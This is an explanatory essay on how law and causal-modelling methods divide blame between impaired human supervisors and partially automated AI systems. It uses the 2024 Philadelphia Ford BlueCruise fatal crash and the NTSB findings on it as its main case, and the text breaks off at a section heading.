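# Apportioning Blame Between Impaired Human Supervisors and AI Systems

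## The problem, shown by one fatal crash

Many AI systems work under a human supervisor who watches them and steps in when they go wrong. Drivers supervise cars that steer themselves, and doctors check the readings of diagnostic software. An *impaired supervisor* is one who is less able to do this because of alcohol, drugs, fatigue, illness or loss of attention. If the system makes a mistake, the supervisor misses it and somebody gets hurt, then courts, insurers and safety agencies have to divide responsibility between the supervisor and whoever built or deployed the system. Three methods exist for this. Legal tests of causation separate the factors that caused a harm from those that did not. Comparative negligence, a rule of civil law, divides fault into percentages. Attributable fractions, which come from epidemiology, estimate what proportion of harms would not have occurred without a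 given exposure. The three methods can give different answers about the same event, and a well-recorded car crash in 2024 can be used to test them.

### The Philadelphia crash of 3 March 2024

At 3:16 in the morning, a Ford Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV, was heading north in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Its driving system, Ford's BlueCruise, steers, accelerates and brakes, and on approved highways it lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. The 23-year-old driver had been in hands-free mode for about a minute and a half. The car was going about 72 mph through a long-term work zone, where the speed limit dropped from 55 to 45 mph.

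A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane ahead of the Ford, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind the Prius to help. A Hyundai Genesis reached them first. Its driver swerved around the two cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. The Ford struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph without swerving or slowing, and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver was standing in the road beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver was getting out of his car. Both men died. The Ford driver had minor injuries.

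The fullest account of this crash is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. The report also covers a crash eight days earlier in San Antonio, Texas, in which the same model of car, also in hands-free mode, ran into another stationary car.

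Recorders in the Philadelphia Ford preserved much of the last half minute before impact. Twenty-six seconds before impact, the driver-facing camera triggered an alert because she had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. Three seconds later it detected her eyes back on the road, and for the final five seconds it classed her as attentive, with high confidence. A still image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, gave investigators reason to doubt that she was attentive. It shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, her left hand holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records rule out a call or text at that moment, but investigators never got access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using another app.

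The car's sensors did little better. They tracked a moving vehicle, most likely the Genesis, until 1.8 seconds before impact. They detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away, and with a confidence of 0, when automatic emergency braking requires a 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, but nobody knows whether it sounded, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

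The equipment largely behaved as Ford had designed it. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford made that choice because its sensors can mistake signs and bridge supports for stopped cars, and a car that brakes hard for a bridge endangers the traffic behind it. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to react to a stationary car at night and at highway speed, as in this crash.

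The Board estimated that the driver's blood alcohol content at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre (g/dL), roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired. A hospital had tested her blood serum about three and a half hours after the crash and found 0.126 g/dL of alcohol. Serum carries more alcohol than whole blood, so the Board divided by 1.2, which gives 0.105. It then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at an assumed 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL an hour. The calculation assumes that she had already absorbed all the alcohol she drank. That assumption is a little less safe here than usual, because a separate test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may delay absorption.

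From this the Board determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicles. It attributed that failure to alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and to distraction, likely by the phone. It said the distraction stemmed from "overreliance on and misuse of" the hands-free system. *Overreliance* means trusting an automated system without properly monitoring it, or using it where it was not designed to work. The Board also named two contributing factors. The first was the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The second was Ford's inadequate integration of its speed-management feature with BlueCruise. The car could read speed limit signs and hold its speed near the limit, but BlueCruise could run with that feature off, and the feature was almost certainly off that night. Even with it on, a driver could set the cruise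 speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

An official list of causes involves some selection. The Board listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, but not in the Philadelphia crash, where the same model failed in much the same way. The Board also does not weight its factors, which it describes as "potentially interacting". It "does not assign fault or blame", and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so a jury hearing a claim over the two deaths would not see the best single account of them.

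The police treated the crash as a drunk-driving case. Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the driver with offenses including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence and involuntary manslaughter, according to ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged*. Her lawyer pointed out that state law requires "that the DUI caused the homicide" and raised the possibility that the system had failed, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Philadelphia Woman Driving Partially Automated Mustang Mach-E Charged After Deadly Crash*. At the end of March 2026, the case still had no trial date, Newsday (2026) reported. That same day, NTSB (2026) announced its findings on both crashes. It blamed overreliance on automation in the headline of its press release and did not mention alcohol in the text.

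### Level 2 automation and the supervisor's task

BlueCruise is a *Level 2* system, also called *partial automation*, on the driving automation scale of the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the human has to watch the road, spot hazards, notice when the automation is failing and be ready to take over at any moment. According to the SAE standard, a Level 2 system will meet some events it cannot recognise or respond to. Handling those events is a routine part of the driver's job, beyond stepping in for rare faults. In the Philadelphia crash, the event was a stopped car in the lane ahead.

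Ford's manual states, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." It also warns that the cruise control has limits, but it does not specifically mention that the system ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, so a driver who had read the whole manual could still have expected the car to slow down.

The NTSB calls the Level 2 driver an "automation monitor" and says bluntly that people do this job badly. Decades of research in several industries have found that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation because their attention drifts when they have little to do. Studies on real roads have found that drivers are more likely to take up other activities in Level 2 mode than when driving manually, and that they look away from the road for longer. Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering and computing at George Mason University, told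 reporters before the Board's meeting that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably also stop thinking about driving.

When a supervisor does need to intervene, there is little time. The curve and slope of the road gave the Ford driver a line of sight of at least 524 feet to the Elantra, about five seconds at 71 mph, though the Genesis may have blocked part of that view. The causation tests address whether a sober driver would have used those seconds well.

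### Four kinds of impairment

Alcohol is the easiest kind of impairment to judge, because the supervisor chose to drink before supervising the machine. A driver who picks up a phone also makes a choice, and the Board treats this phone use as intentional misuse.

Other impairments are *imposed*. A safety operator at the end of a double shift may react as slowly as someone who has been drinking. But whoever drew up the schedule is largely responsible for her working that long, so blaming her alone would ignore their part.

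Impairment can also be *sudden*, as with a stroke or a seizure, and then there may be no one to blame. Sudden impairment can be hard to tell apart from the chosen kind afterward. The driver of the stationary car in San Antonio had a blood alcohol content above 0.3 g/dL, enough to knock out an occasional drinker, but he also had heart disease that could have disabled him without warning. The Board could not determine why his car was stopped in the middle lane of a highway. He was not supervising any automation, but the same doubt could arise about someone who was.

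The remaining kind comes from the supervised system itself. When automation copes for mile after mile, its supervisor comes to believe that watching is unnecessary. The Ford driver in San Antonio showed no signs of intoxication. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the road for a total of one second, in three glances, and looked at the navigation screen the rest of the time. The Board traced this to overreliance on the automation. The Board distinguishes mind-wandering, which is unintentional, from deliberate misuse such as texting or watching videos. The distinction matters for blame, though a driver can move from one to the other on a single trip. How much of the lapse is due to the design, including the design of driver monitoring, is a separate question.

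One person can have several kinds of impairment at once. The Philadelphia driver had drunk alcohol, which was her choice, and had also come to rely on the car, which the car had partly caused. Often the evidence does not show which kind was involved. Viviani (2026), in *Dashcam*, reports on a Tesla driver who said he had been asleep with self-driving on before his car hit a California Highway Patrol cruiser and injured two people. He might have stayed up late for fun, come off a night shift, had an undiagnosed sleep disorder, or nodded off from the boredom of watching the car drive itself. The blame would fall differently in each case.

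### Four questions inside "who is to blame?"

People who ask who was to blame in Philadelphia are usually asking several questions, including whether a given factor was a cause of the deaths and whether it was wrongful. A factor can be one without the other. The Elantra driver's decision to stop behind a broken-down car contributed to his death, but few people would call it a wrong. Conversely, the Ford driver may have broken the law without cannabis having slowed her reactions. Pennsylvania prohibits driving with any detectable amount of cannabis in the blood, and her sample contained 7 nanograms of THC per millilitre. In an occasional user, that level may mean use within the past several hours, but in a frequent user it can last well beyond the drug's effects.

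If alcohol, the phone, the speed and Ford's design all count as causes, someone who has to pay or decide what to fix first will want to know each one's *share*, such as whether alcohol was nearly all of the cause or a third of it. The Board ranks a "contributing" factor below the probable cause but assigns no number to either.

The last issue is *counting*. The same two deaths can correctly appear in both a federal file of crashes with a Level 2 system in use and the national total of deaths involving drunk drivers.

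Each of the three methods addresses a different part of this problem. The answers in the table's last column are invented to show what form each would take for Philadelphia.

| Method | Question it answers | Output | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tests of causation | Was this factor a cause? | Yes or no, factor by factor | "Alcohol: yes. Cannabis: no." |
| Comparative negligence | How large is each party's share of the fault? | Percentages of fault that add up to 100 | "Driver 80, Ford 20." |
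| Attributable fractions | What proportion of harms like this would not have occurred without the factor? | A fraction of risk, across a group of cases | "60 of every 100 such crashes would not have happened with sober drivers." |

None of the methods establishes by itself whether conduct was wrongful. Comparative negligence requires that finding, while the causation tests and attributable fractions do not. It assigns percentages only to parties at fault, so a court must first find fault, such as careless driving or a defective design. Counting is separate from all three methods. It follows a rule written by whoever maintains the database, and that rule may draw on any of the methods or none.

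The outputs do not convert into one another either. A "yes" for alcohol does not establish how much it contributed. Similarly, a driver who carries 80 percent of the fault did not necessarily contribute 80 percent of the risk. The fault figure is a judgement about the parties to one crash, while the risk figure is an estimate about many crashes, most of them involving other people. They are easy to confuse because both are percentages.

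### Who answers for the system

"The AI's share" is shorthand for a share borne by a person or a company: the developer who built the software, the manufacturer who put it into a product, the deployer who runs it or has staff and customers work with it, or the user. An AI system such as BlueCruise is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing with which to pay damages.

The Board's findings on its two crashes show the difference this makes. In San Antonio, the contributing factor is the inability of the "partial automation system" to detect a stationary car. In Philadelphia, it is the Ford Motor Company's inadequate integration of two features, a decision by a company that could be at fault and could pay damages. Before a finding about a machine, like the San Antonio one, can support a claim for damages, a lawyer has to turn it into a claim about a company, for instance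 that Ford should not have sold hands-free driving at speeds where the car could not be expected to detect a stopped vehicle.

More than one company may contribute to a system. Ford sold the car and the BlueCruise subscription, but another firm supplied the detailed road maps, and the map in this car still listed the limit on that stretch as 55 mph when the posted limit was 45. If a hospital licenses a diagnostic model through a vendor, the developer, vendor and hospital might split the system's share of the blame before anyone compares it with the share of the doctor who was too tired to catch the error.

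The driver may also be blamed for the machine's failure, not just her own. This could happen if no company did wrong in selling a car that could not detect the Elantra, because every such system has limits and the driver had agreed to compensate for them. Carmakers lean towards this view when they stress, as Newsday reports of Ford and others, that the driver must be ready to take control at any time.

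## Legal tests for whether each was a cause

A court can hold the Ford driver or Ford liable for the two deaths in Philadelphia only if it finds that something that party did wrong was a *factual cause* of them, meaning roughly that it helped bring them about. A party that factually caused harm must pay only for the harms that also fall within its *scope of liability*, a separate limit also known as proximate cause. Factual cause is usually easy to decide, but it gets hard when two safeguards fail together, as when an AI system makes an error and its supervisor misses it.

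### The but-for test

Under the standard test, wrongful conduct is a *but-for cause* of harm if the harm would not have happened without that conduct, with everything else unchanged. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* adopts this test in section 26. A Restatement is a summary of American case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts don't have to follow it, but many do.

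Every harm has many but-for causes. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, gives the example of a fire that starts when a spark lands on a dry leaf. The spark was necessary, but so were oxygen and favorable weather. The Restatement therefore requires only that the wrongful conduct be one of the causes. Proof that one party contributed to the deaths, Ford through its design or the driver through her drinking, would not clear the other.

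The court pictures what would have happened without the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct. Fischer gives the example of a steam locomotive that runs without a spark arrester and sets fire to the brush beside the track. If the railroad was careless in leaving off the arrester, the court pictures the same train on the same day with one fitted. If the railroad was careless to run any steam train in such dry weather, the court pictures no train. Leon Green, a law school dean, would have skipped this step and counted any of the defendant's conduct, which in Ford's case would include building the car. Most courts have rejected his view.

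Supervisors mostly do harm by failing to act, and omissions make the thought experiment harder. Suppose the victims' families claim that Ford's collision warning came too late. They would have to show that a better system would have sounded it earlier, that this driver would have noticed, that she would have braked or steered, and that the men would then have lived. Fischer argues that each added step weakens the proof, and guesses about how a person would have reacted are especially unreliable. People who testify that they would have heeded a warning have an obvious interest in saying so, and some courts refuse to hear such testimony. If the missing precaution was meant to prevent exactly this kind of accident, courts may help plaintiffs by letting a jury decide on thin evidence, or by presuming that the precaution would have worked unless the defendant shows otherwise.

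Riley v. Tesla, a 2025 federal appeals decision under Florida law, shows that a plaintiff may have to prove that a missing safety feature would probably have saved the victim. An 18-year-old lost control of a Tesla at 116 mph and died in the fire that followed. His estate argued that the battery pack should have contained a material that slows the spread of fire. According to Casemine's *But-For Causation Controls EV Fire-Spread Design Claims Under Florida Law*, the court was willing to assume that the material would have slowed this fire, but the claim failed because the estate had no evidence that he would probably have survived. A claim about a warning or a braking system could fail for the same reason if the plaintiff can show only that it would have improved the victims' chances by some unknown amount.

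### Backups and chains

What the but-for test gives for a human and a machine depends on how they share the job of preventing harm.

An arrangement in which either the human supervisor or the AI system can prevent the harm alone can be called a *backup*. For example, a hospital's software and a nurse both check each drug dose, so a patient gets a fatal dose only if both miss the error. Suppose the software has a bug, the nurse is drunk, both miss an error, and the patient dies. The patient would have lived if either the software had worked or the nurse had been sober, so both failures are but-for causes of the death.

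In the other arrangement, a *chain*, preventing harm requires both the AI system and the human supervisor to do their jobs. For example, software monitors a patient's heartbeat and sounds an alarm, but only the nurse can treat the patient. One night the alarm fails to sound while the nurse is in a drunken sleep, and the patient dies. Correcting only one failure would not have saved the patient, because the drunk nurse would have slept through a working alarm, and a sober nurse would have had no alarm to hear. Neither failure was necessary for the death, so neither is a but-for cause, even though both parties did wrong.

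The same arrangements can be written as conditions. Let S equal 1 if the system works and 0 if it fails, and let H be defined the same way for the human. In a backup, the patient is safe if S = 1 or H = 1. In a chain, the patient is safe only if S = 1 and H = 1.

When an alarm can prevent a death only by alerting a nurse, its manufacturer oddly has a stronger defense if the nurse is impaired. The alarm's failure to sound is a but-for cause of the death if she was alert, but not if she was too drunk to respond, because the patient would have died anyway.

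Courts faced this problem long before AI. In Rouleau v. Blotner, a 1931 New Hampshire case that Fischer discusses, a driver turned in front of an oncoming car without signaling. The other driver was not looking, so the court held that the missing signal did not cause the accident. In a 1920 federal case, a barge captain who could not swim fell overboard and drowned, and the barge carried no life buoy. He sank before anyone could have thrown him one, so the court found that the missing buoy made no provable difference. Fischer notes that the captain's inability to stay afloat would fail the same test, because even if he had stayed afloat longer, nobody had a buoy to throw him.

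### Brakes that the driver never pressed

The standard example of a chain comes from Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams, decided by the Alabama Supreme Court in 1928. In the textbook version, a rental company fails to repair a car's brakes, the driver never presses them, and the car hits a pedestrian. Correcting only one of these failures would not have prevented the collision, because stopping the car required both working brakes and a driver who pressed them.

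In the real case, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, the court's opinion (Sayre, 1928) describes the evidence about the brakes as in "irreconcilable conflict". Some of it suggested that the brakes were irrelevant because the driver had sped across a crowded crossing without trying to use them. The trial judge refused to give the jury two instructions that the company wanted on this point. The Supreme Court thought the instructions correct and sent the case back. It never settled whether the brakes were bad, so it never had to decide what follows if both failures happened. Scholars have often cited the case as if it had decided this. Fischer reports a holding that the company was not liable because its negligence did not cause the accident. Richard Wright, an American law professor whose work on causation has shaped much of this debate, admitted the mistake in a message to other scholars,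 *Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (Wright, 2025). He now reads the court as finding too little evidence of a defect. That reading is closer to the opinion, but the court reversed because the trial judge had refused the instructions.

The textbook version is still useful, because the but-for answer to it seems wrong to most people. Lawyers have tried several repairs.

#### Substantial factor

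The oldest fix for the but-for test comes from cases about merging fires. A railroad carelessly starts a fire that joins another, and together they burn down a house that either would have burned down alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire is a cause, because the house would have burned down without it. In Anderson, a 1920 Minnesota case, the court held the railroad liable anyway, and later courts told juries to ask whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in producing the harm.

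The substantial factor test amounts to one vague question. Fischer complains that nobody has meaningfully defined "substantial", so a jury may answer however it likes. A jury can also use the test either to decide whether conduct was a cause or to excuse a cause that seems too trivial to matter, like a lit match thrown into a forest fire, and its verdict does not reveal which it did. Where several possible causes exist, courts have often reduced the test to whether the defendant created a substantial risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Putting the `but for' Back into Concurrent Causation*, and some do not require the plaintiff to show that the harm would otherwise have been avoided.

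The third Restatement dropped the substantial-factor test. Garmisa (2021) reports that the Restatement's reasons persuaded the highest court of Massachusetts to return to the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Florida keeps the substantial-factor test for independent causes that were each sufficient for the harm. In Riley, the court refused to apply it to the missing battery material, since the material could only slow a fire that something else had started. A collision warning that fails to sound is in much the same position, because its failure doesn't start the events that lead to the collision.

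#### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea in *Causation in the Law*, and Wright refined and named the test. It works in three steps:

1. List the conditions that were actually present.
2. Pick out a set of them that was enough to produce the harm.
3. Remove the factor in question. If the set is no longer enough, the factor was a cause.

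In the textbook brakes case, the moving car, the pedestrian in its path and the defective brakes form a set that is enough for a collision whatever the driver does, since pressing the brakes would not stop the car. Without the defect, the set is no longer enough, because a driver with good brakes could have stopped. The defect was therefore a cause. If the driver's failure to brake replaces the defect in the set, the same reasoning makes her failure a cause too.

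The freedom to choose the set is also the test's weak point. Hart and Honoré required each factor to be strong enough, together with the surrounding conditions, to produce the harm. Wright also counts weaker factors. He would treat a small fire that could not have burned down the house alone as a cause if it joined a big one. He describes the big fire as "at least large enough" to do the damage when combined with a fire the size of the small one, and the small fire is necessary to a set described that way. Mark Kelman, another legal scholar, called this extension "hopelessly vague" and "manipulable" in a passage Fischer quotes. The dispute affects how to treat the cannabis in the Philadelphia driver's blood. If the alcohol alone would have made her miss the stopped car, Hart and Honoré's version would leave out a small extra effect from cannabis, while Wright's could include it.

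#### Section 27 of the Restatement

Section 27 reaches a similar result with a simpler test. For each act, a court asks whether it would have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time if the other act had not happened. If each would have been, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm", in the wording given by Open Casebook. To apply this to the brakes, we have to read "act" to include a failure to act. The court first imagines that the driver had pressed the pedal, in which case the defect would have made the difference. It then imagines that the brakes had worked, in which case her failure to press the pedal would have made the difference, so both are causes.

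Older authorities would have cleared a wrongdoer whose fire merged with a natural one, because the victim would have lost the house anyway. Sebok (2024) says that section 27 instead firmly follows the Anderson case, in which the other fire was of innocent origin. This matters for supervisors who are impaired through no fault of their own. If the nurse in the heart-monitor example had suffered a stroke, the company behind the silent alarm could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have answered it. But calling the alarm a cause does not establish how much its maker should pay. Sebok notes in *Damages* that section 27 defers that question, and that the later Restatement on remedies makes two wrongdoers in this position liable for all or part of the damages.

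#### Which failure came first

Wright no longer treats the two failures in the brakes case as equal. He argues that braking is a process that needs several things to go right, and that the first omission to irretrievably ruin the process causes it to fail. He writes, "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." If the brakes were defective, the process had failed before the driver reached the crossing, so the defect was a cause of the injury and her failure to press the pedal was not.

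This breaks the tie, but it clears a driver who made no attempt to stop before hitting someone, which many people will find hard to accept. It also makes the answer depend on when each failure is said to have occurred. Suppose the Philadelphia driver was too drunk to respond to any warning. She had then failed as a supervisor before she reached the work zone. If the Ford's sensors failed only in the last few seconds, when they did not pick out the stationary car, she would be the cause. But the sensors had been limited in this way since Ford built the car in or before 2022, and if their failure dates from then, it came before hers.

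| Test | Backup: either could have prevented the harm | Chain: prevention needed both |
|---|---|---|
| But-for (section 26) | Both failures are causes | Neither is |
| Substantial factor | Both can be | The jury decides, with little guidance |
| NESS | Both are | Both are |
| Section 27 | Not needed, since section 26 already counts both | Both are |
| Wright's 2025 rule | Both are | Only the first failure that could not be undone |

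Wright applied his rule to a fatal crash in Florida for which a jury held both Tesla and the driver liable in August 2025. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone and was going too fast when his car reached a T-intersection. His foot on the accelerator overrode the automatic braking. Wright thinks the jury was right. This was a backup, in which the driver could have stopped the car by paying attention and Tesla could have designed it to stop by itself, so both failures were but-for causes. He is more cautious about the claim that Tesla should have made the driver keep his eyes on the road, because that omission was a cause only if a driver who was watching would have seen the danger and braked in time. Tesla has appealed, and the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* supports the appeal.

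### Would a sober, attentive driver have stopped?

The Philadelphia Ford had both arrangements, in two systems that a driver watching the road would not have needed. Its emergency braking was a backup to the driver because it could work without her, while its collision warning was one link in a chain because it could help only if she responded.

An alert driver could have stopped before hitting the Elantra, even at 71 mph. The NTSB cites a simulator study in which drivers took about 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short glance away from the road, and about 2 seconds after a longer one. It also treats a deceleration of 1 g (equal to the pull of gravity) as typical of full braking for a car like this on a dry, level road. At 71 mph a car covers 104 feet per second, so it would travel 156 to 208 feet while the driver reacted and about 168 feet while braking, or roughly 325 to 375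 feet in total. That is less than the unobstructed line of sight, which was at least 524 feet.

But the Genesis may have blocked the view. The Ford's sensors show the Genesis in the center lane, clear of the stopped cars, two seconds before the impact. Nobody knows when it changed lanes, because the module that tracked it kept only two seconds of data. If the Elantra came into view two seconds ahead, an alert driver at 71 mph would have had about half a second to brake and would still have hit the Elantra at around 60 mph, unless she swerved. At 45 mph, a driver needs about 165 to 200 feet to react and stop, so stopping in time would be much easier with a partly blocked view.

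A sober driver might also have crashed. It is hard to tell at night that the car ahead is stationary, and few drivers expect a stopped car in the left lane of a highway at three in the morning. In one laboratory study that the Board cites, where only 1 percent of the road scenes contained a hazard, people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious hazards. The police report did not indicate that the Genesis driver was impaired or distracted, yet she lost control while avoiding the stopped cars. However, her swerve should have alerted any attentive driver behind her, and so should the Elantra's rear lights, at least some of which appeared to be lit.

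The Board concluded that an attentive driver at the posted speed limit would likely have had time to detect the hazard and "at least initiate an avoidance maneuver". This supports a finding that the driver's conduct as a whole was a but-for cause of the deaths, although starting a maneuver might not have prevented them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of alcohol alone, because the Board's hypothetical driver was sober, watching the road and driving 27 mph slower than the real one.

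To test whether the alcohol was a cause, we keep the speed and the phone and remove only the drink. A sober woman looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel might well have hit the Elantra too, and so might a drunk woman with no phone. If so, her drinking and her phone use form a chain within one person, because she had to be both sober and looking to stop in time, and neither is a but-for cause. This hardly matters in a civil suit, where the families can treat the drink, the phone and the speed as one course of careless driving and compare it with careful driving. It matters more in the criminal case, where her lawyer has stressed that the DUI itself must be shown to have caused the deaths. Prosecutors might answer, as in the example of the train that should not have run at all, that she was wrong to drive, and that her car would not have hit anyone if she had stayed off the road.

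### The system compared with what?

The car did not brake, and two men died. Whether its failure to brake was a cause of the deaths depends on which of several hypothetical cars one compares it with.

The Ford did nothing unusual for a car of its time. Its warning and braking systems had done well in the main safety tests, but the tests with a stopped car only went up to about 50 mph. The Board found that the Ford's collision-avoidance systems likely could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. The crash probably would still have happened with another good 2022 car in the Ford's place.

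Two months after the crash, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a stricter standard, which most new cars must meet from September 2029. Emergency braking will have to avoid hitting a stopped car at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, it only has to activate, with no minimum reduction in speed. A car that met this standard would have had to brake in Philadelphia, but it could still have hit the Elantra hard.

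The Board used the San Antonio crash to estimate what such braking might achieve. A car traveling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit at about 39 mph. In rear-end collisions, that reduction in speed lowers the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to under 1 percent. These figures are hard to apply to the Philadelphia crash, where one of the victims was on foot and could easily have died in an impact at 39 mph.

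If the Ford had been going slower, at 45 mph, the new standard would have required it to avoid the Elantra altogether, "thus preventing the two fatalities", according to the Board. At that speed, even the Ford as built would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the impact.

| The real car compared with | Likely result | Was the car's shortcoming a but-for cause? |
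|---|---|---|
| A good car of 2022, at 72 mph | Much the same crash | Probably not |
| A car that meets the 2029 standard, at 72 mph | Some braking before impact | Unclear |
| A car that meets the 2029 standard, at 45 mph | No collision | Yes |
| The same Ford, with its speed held to 45 mph | More time to react and perhaps an earlier warning or a softer impact | Possibly |
| The same Ford, with hands-free mode blocked in work zones | A drunk driver steering for herself | Nobody knows |

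The facts of the crash are the same in every row, so the claim that the AI caused the deaths is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison. People who dispute the claim are often disagreeing about what a carmaker should have sold.

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's claim about what Ford did wrong sets the baseline. If the families claim that Ford should have met the 2029 standard in 2022, Ford can reply that the standard did not yet exist. The families could point out that NHTSA had concluded from research in 2020 that testing emergency braking at higher speeds was practicable, but a feasible test does not prove that Ford could have sold a car that passed it. A claim about speed is easier to make, since Ford could have required drivers to keep the car's speed-limit feature on in hands-free mode. Under that claim, the driver and Ford can both be but-for causes, since an attentive driver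 might have stopped in time from 72 mph and an inattentive one might have done less harm at 45 mph. The second inference is the weak point, because the driver might have failed to notice the Elantra even with 7.9 seconds to see it. The outcome would then depend on what the 2022 braking system would have done at 45 mph in the dark.

### Degrees of responsibility for a single event

The legal tests give a yes-or-no answer. Computer scientists have built graded versions using *structural causal models*, which list the relevant variables and give an equation for how each depends on the others. A model of the drug-dose example needs three variables: whether the software worked, whether the nurse performed properly, and whether the patient died.

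Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define *actual causation*. Roughly, a failure is an actual cause of a harm if the harm would have depended on it under some permitted change to the other variables. When the harm already depends on the failure, no change is needed, and the definition agrees with the but-for test. In a chain, one first supposes that the other failure did not happen. If the nurse had been sober, the patient's life would have depended on the alarm, so the silent alarm counts as a cause. The nurse's impairment also counts, because the patient's life would have depended on the nurse if the alarm had worked. This reasoning resembles that of section 27. Halpern's later version of the definition instead treats the two failures together as the cause and each as a part of it.

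Hana Chockler and Halpern measure this with a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the factor in question. In their example of a two-candidate election, if the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of her voters has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If she wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before a single vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

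For the two arrangements the calculation is short:

- Backup: correcting either failure alone prevents the harm, so k = 0 for each. The human's responsibility is 1, and so is the system's.
- Chain: one must correct the other failure first, so k = 1 for each. Each has a responsibility of 1/2.

These numbers can't be used as shares of the damages, because in a backup they add up to 2 rather than 1. They also fall as more things go wrong. A manufacturer whose alarm fails has a responsibility of 1 if the nurse is alert but only 1/2 if she is drunk. The but-for test gives the manufacturer a similar but larger advantage.

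The result also depends on how finely the modeler divides up events. Suppose a warning in the Ford would have saved the men only if the driver had been both sober and off her phone. If the model has a single variable for "driver responds", Ford's responsibility for the missing warning is 1/2. It falls by a third, to 1/3, if drinking and phone use are separate variables that feed directly into the outcome, because two things then have to change before the warning matters.

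### Judging agents by what they should have known

Actual causation does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern added a measure of blame that does, defined as an agent's expected responsibility across the situations the agent considers possible. Someone who has no idea that an action could do harm gets little blame for it. This is a problem when a supervisor is impaired, because alcohol, sleep and distraction all reduce what a person knows. A driver who never saw the Elantra did not know she needed to brake, so she could get little blame even if impairment was the reason she didn't see it.

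*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes judging agents by what they should have known. Its model covers systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. An error is *inevitable* if a human working without the AI would also have made it, and *avoidable* otherwise. The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism are responsible for avoidable errors, since a flag would have prevented them. They are also responsible for inevitable errors that the AI failed to flag, even though flagging would have changed nothing, because a responsible AI should always consider asking for help. The human is responsible only for inevitable errors that the AI did flag.

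An experiment tested this on pneumonia diagnosis, using 5,863 chest X-rays. A weak neural network served as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had flagged only 2 of the 85. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. This is a clear result about an overconfident AI, but the experiment did not include an impaired human supervisor.

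The model's categories give strange results when the doctor is drunk and misreads an X-ray that the AI flagged. If the human in the comparison is the same doctor in the same drunken state, the error is inevitable and she is responsible, but "inevitable" is an odd word for a mistake she would not have made sober. If the comparison is with a sober doctor, the error is avoidable, and the rule as written assigns responsibility to the AI and its designer, even though they did what they should have done. Qi and her colleagues did not plan for this case because they assumed that the reviewer and the doctor in the comparison would perform alike.

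The model also fits cars badly. A Level 2 driver has to watch everything, whether or not the car flags it. The Philadelphia Ford gave a warning only at the last moment, too late for any driver to use. The model's yes-or-no variable for flagging still counts this case as flagged, just as it would if the warning had come five seconds earlier.

A test based on what someone should have known can still work despite these problems if it applies to the supervisor as well as the AI. One way is to hold impaired supervisors to what they would have known if they were fit for the job. Negligence law already does this with people who choose to drink, by comparing them with a reasonable sober person. Under this standard, the Philadelphia driver would not be excused for failing to see what a sober driver would have seen. But if the Genesis had hidden the Elantra until the last two seconds, a sober driver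 would not have known in time either, so the standard would not count the Philadelphia driver's ignorance against her.

The other way is to judge an earlier decision, made while the person could still think clearly. For the Philadelphia driver, it is enough that before she started drinking, she could have known that driving home drunk might kill someone. She did not need to foresee a broken-down Prius on Interstate 95. This approach distinguishes kinds of impairment better than a single standard of fitness does, because when a work schedule, a stroke or the car's own design impaired the supervisor, someone else may have made the earlier decision, or there may have been no such decision.

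## When the system helps to cause the supervisor's failure

The causation tests are easiest to apply when the human and the machine fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a car misses one hazard in 1,000 and its driver misses one in 20. If neither affects the other, they both miss one hazard in 20,000. But months of smooth driving by the car may persuade the driver that she no longer needs to watch. If she then misses one hazard in five, they both miss one in 5,000. Crashes quadruple even though the car works exactly as well as before. Listing the sensor failure and the driver's lapse as two separate causes would leave out the car's part in the lapse.

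### Attention with the system on

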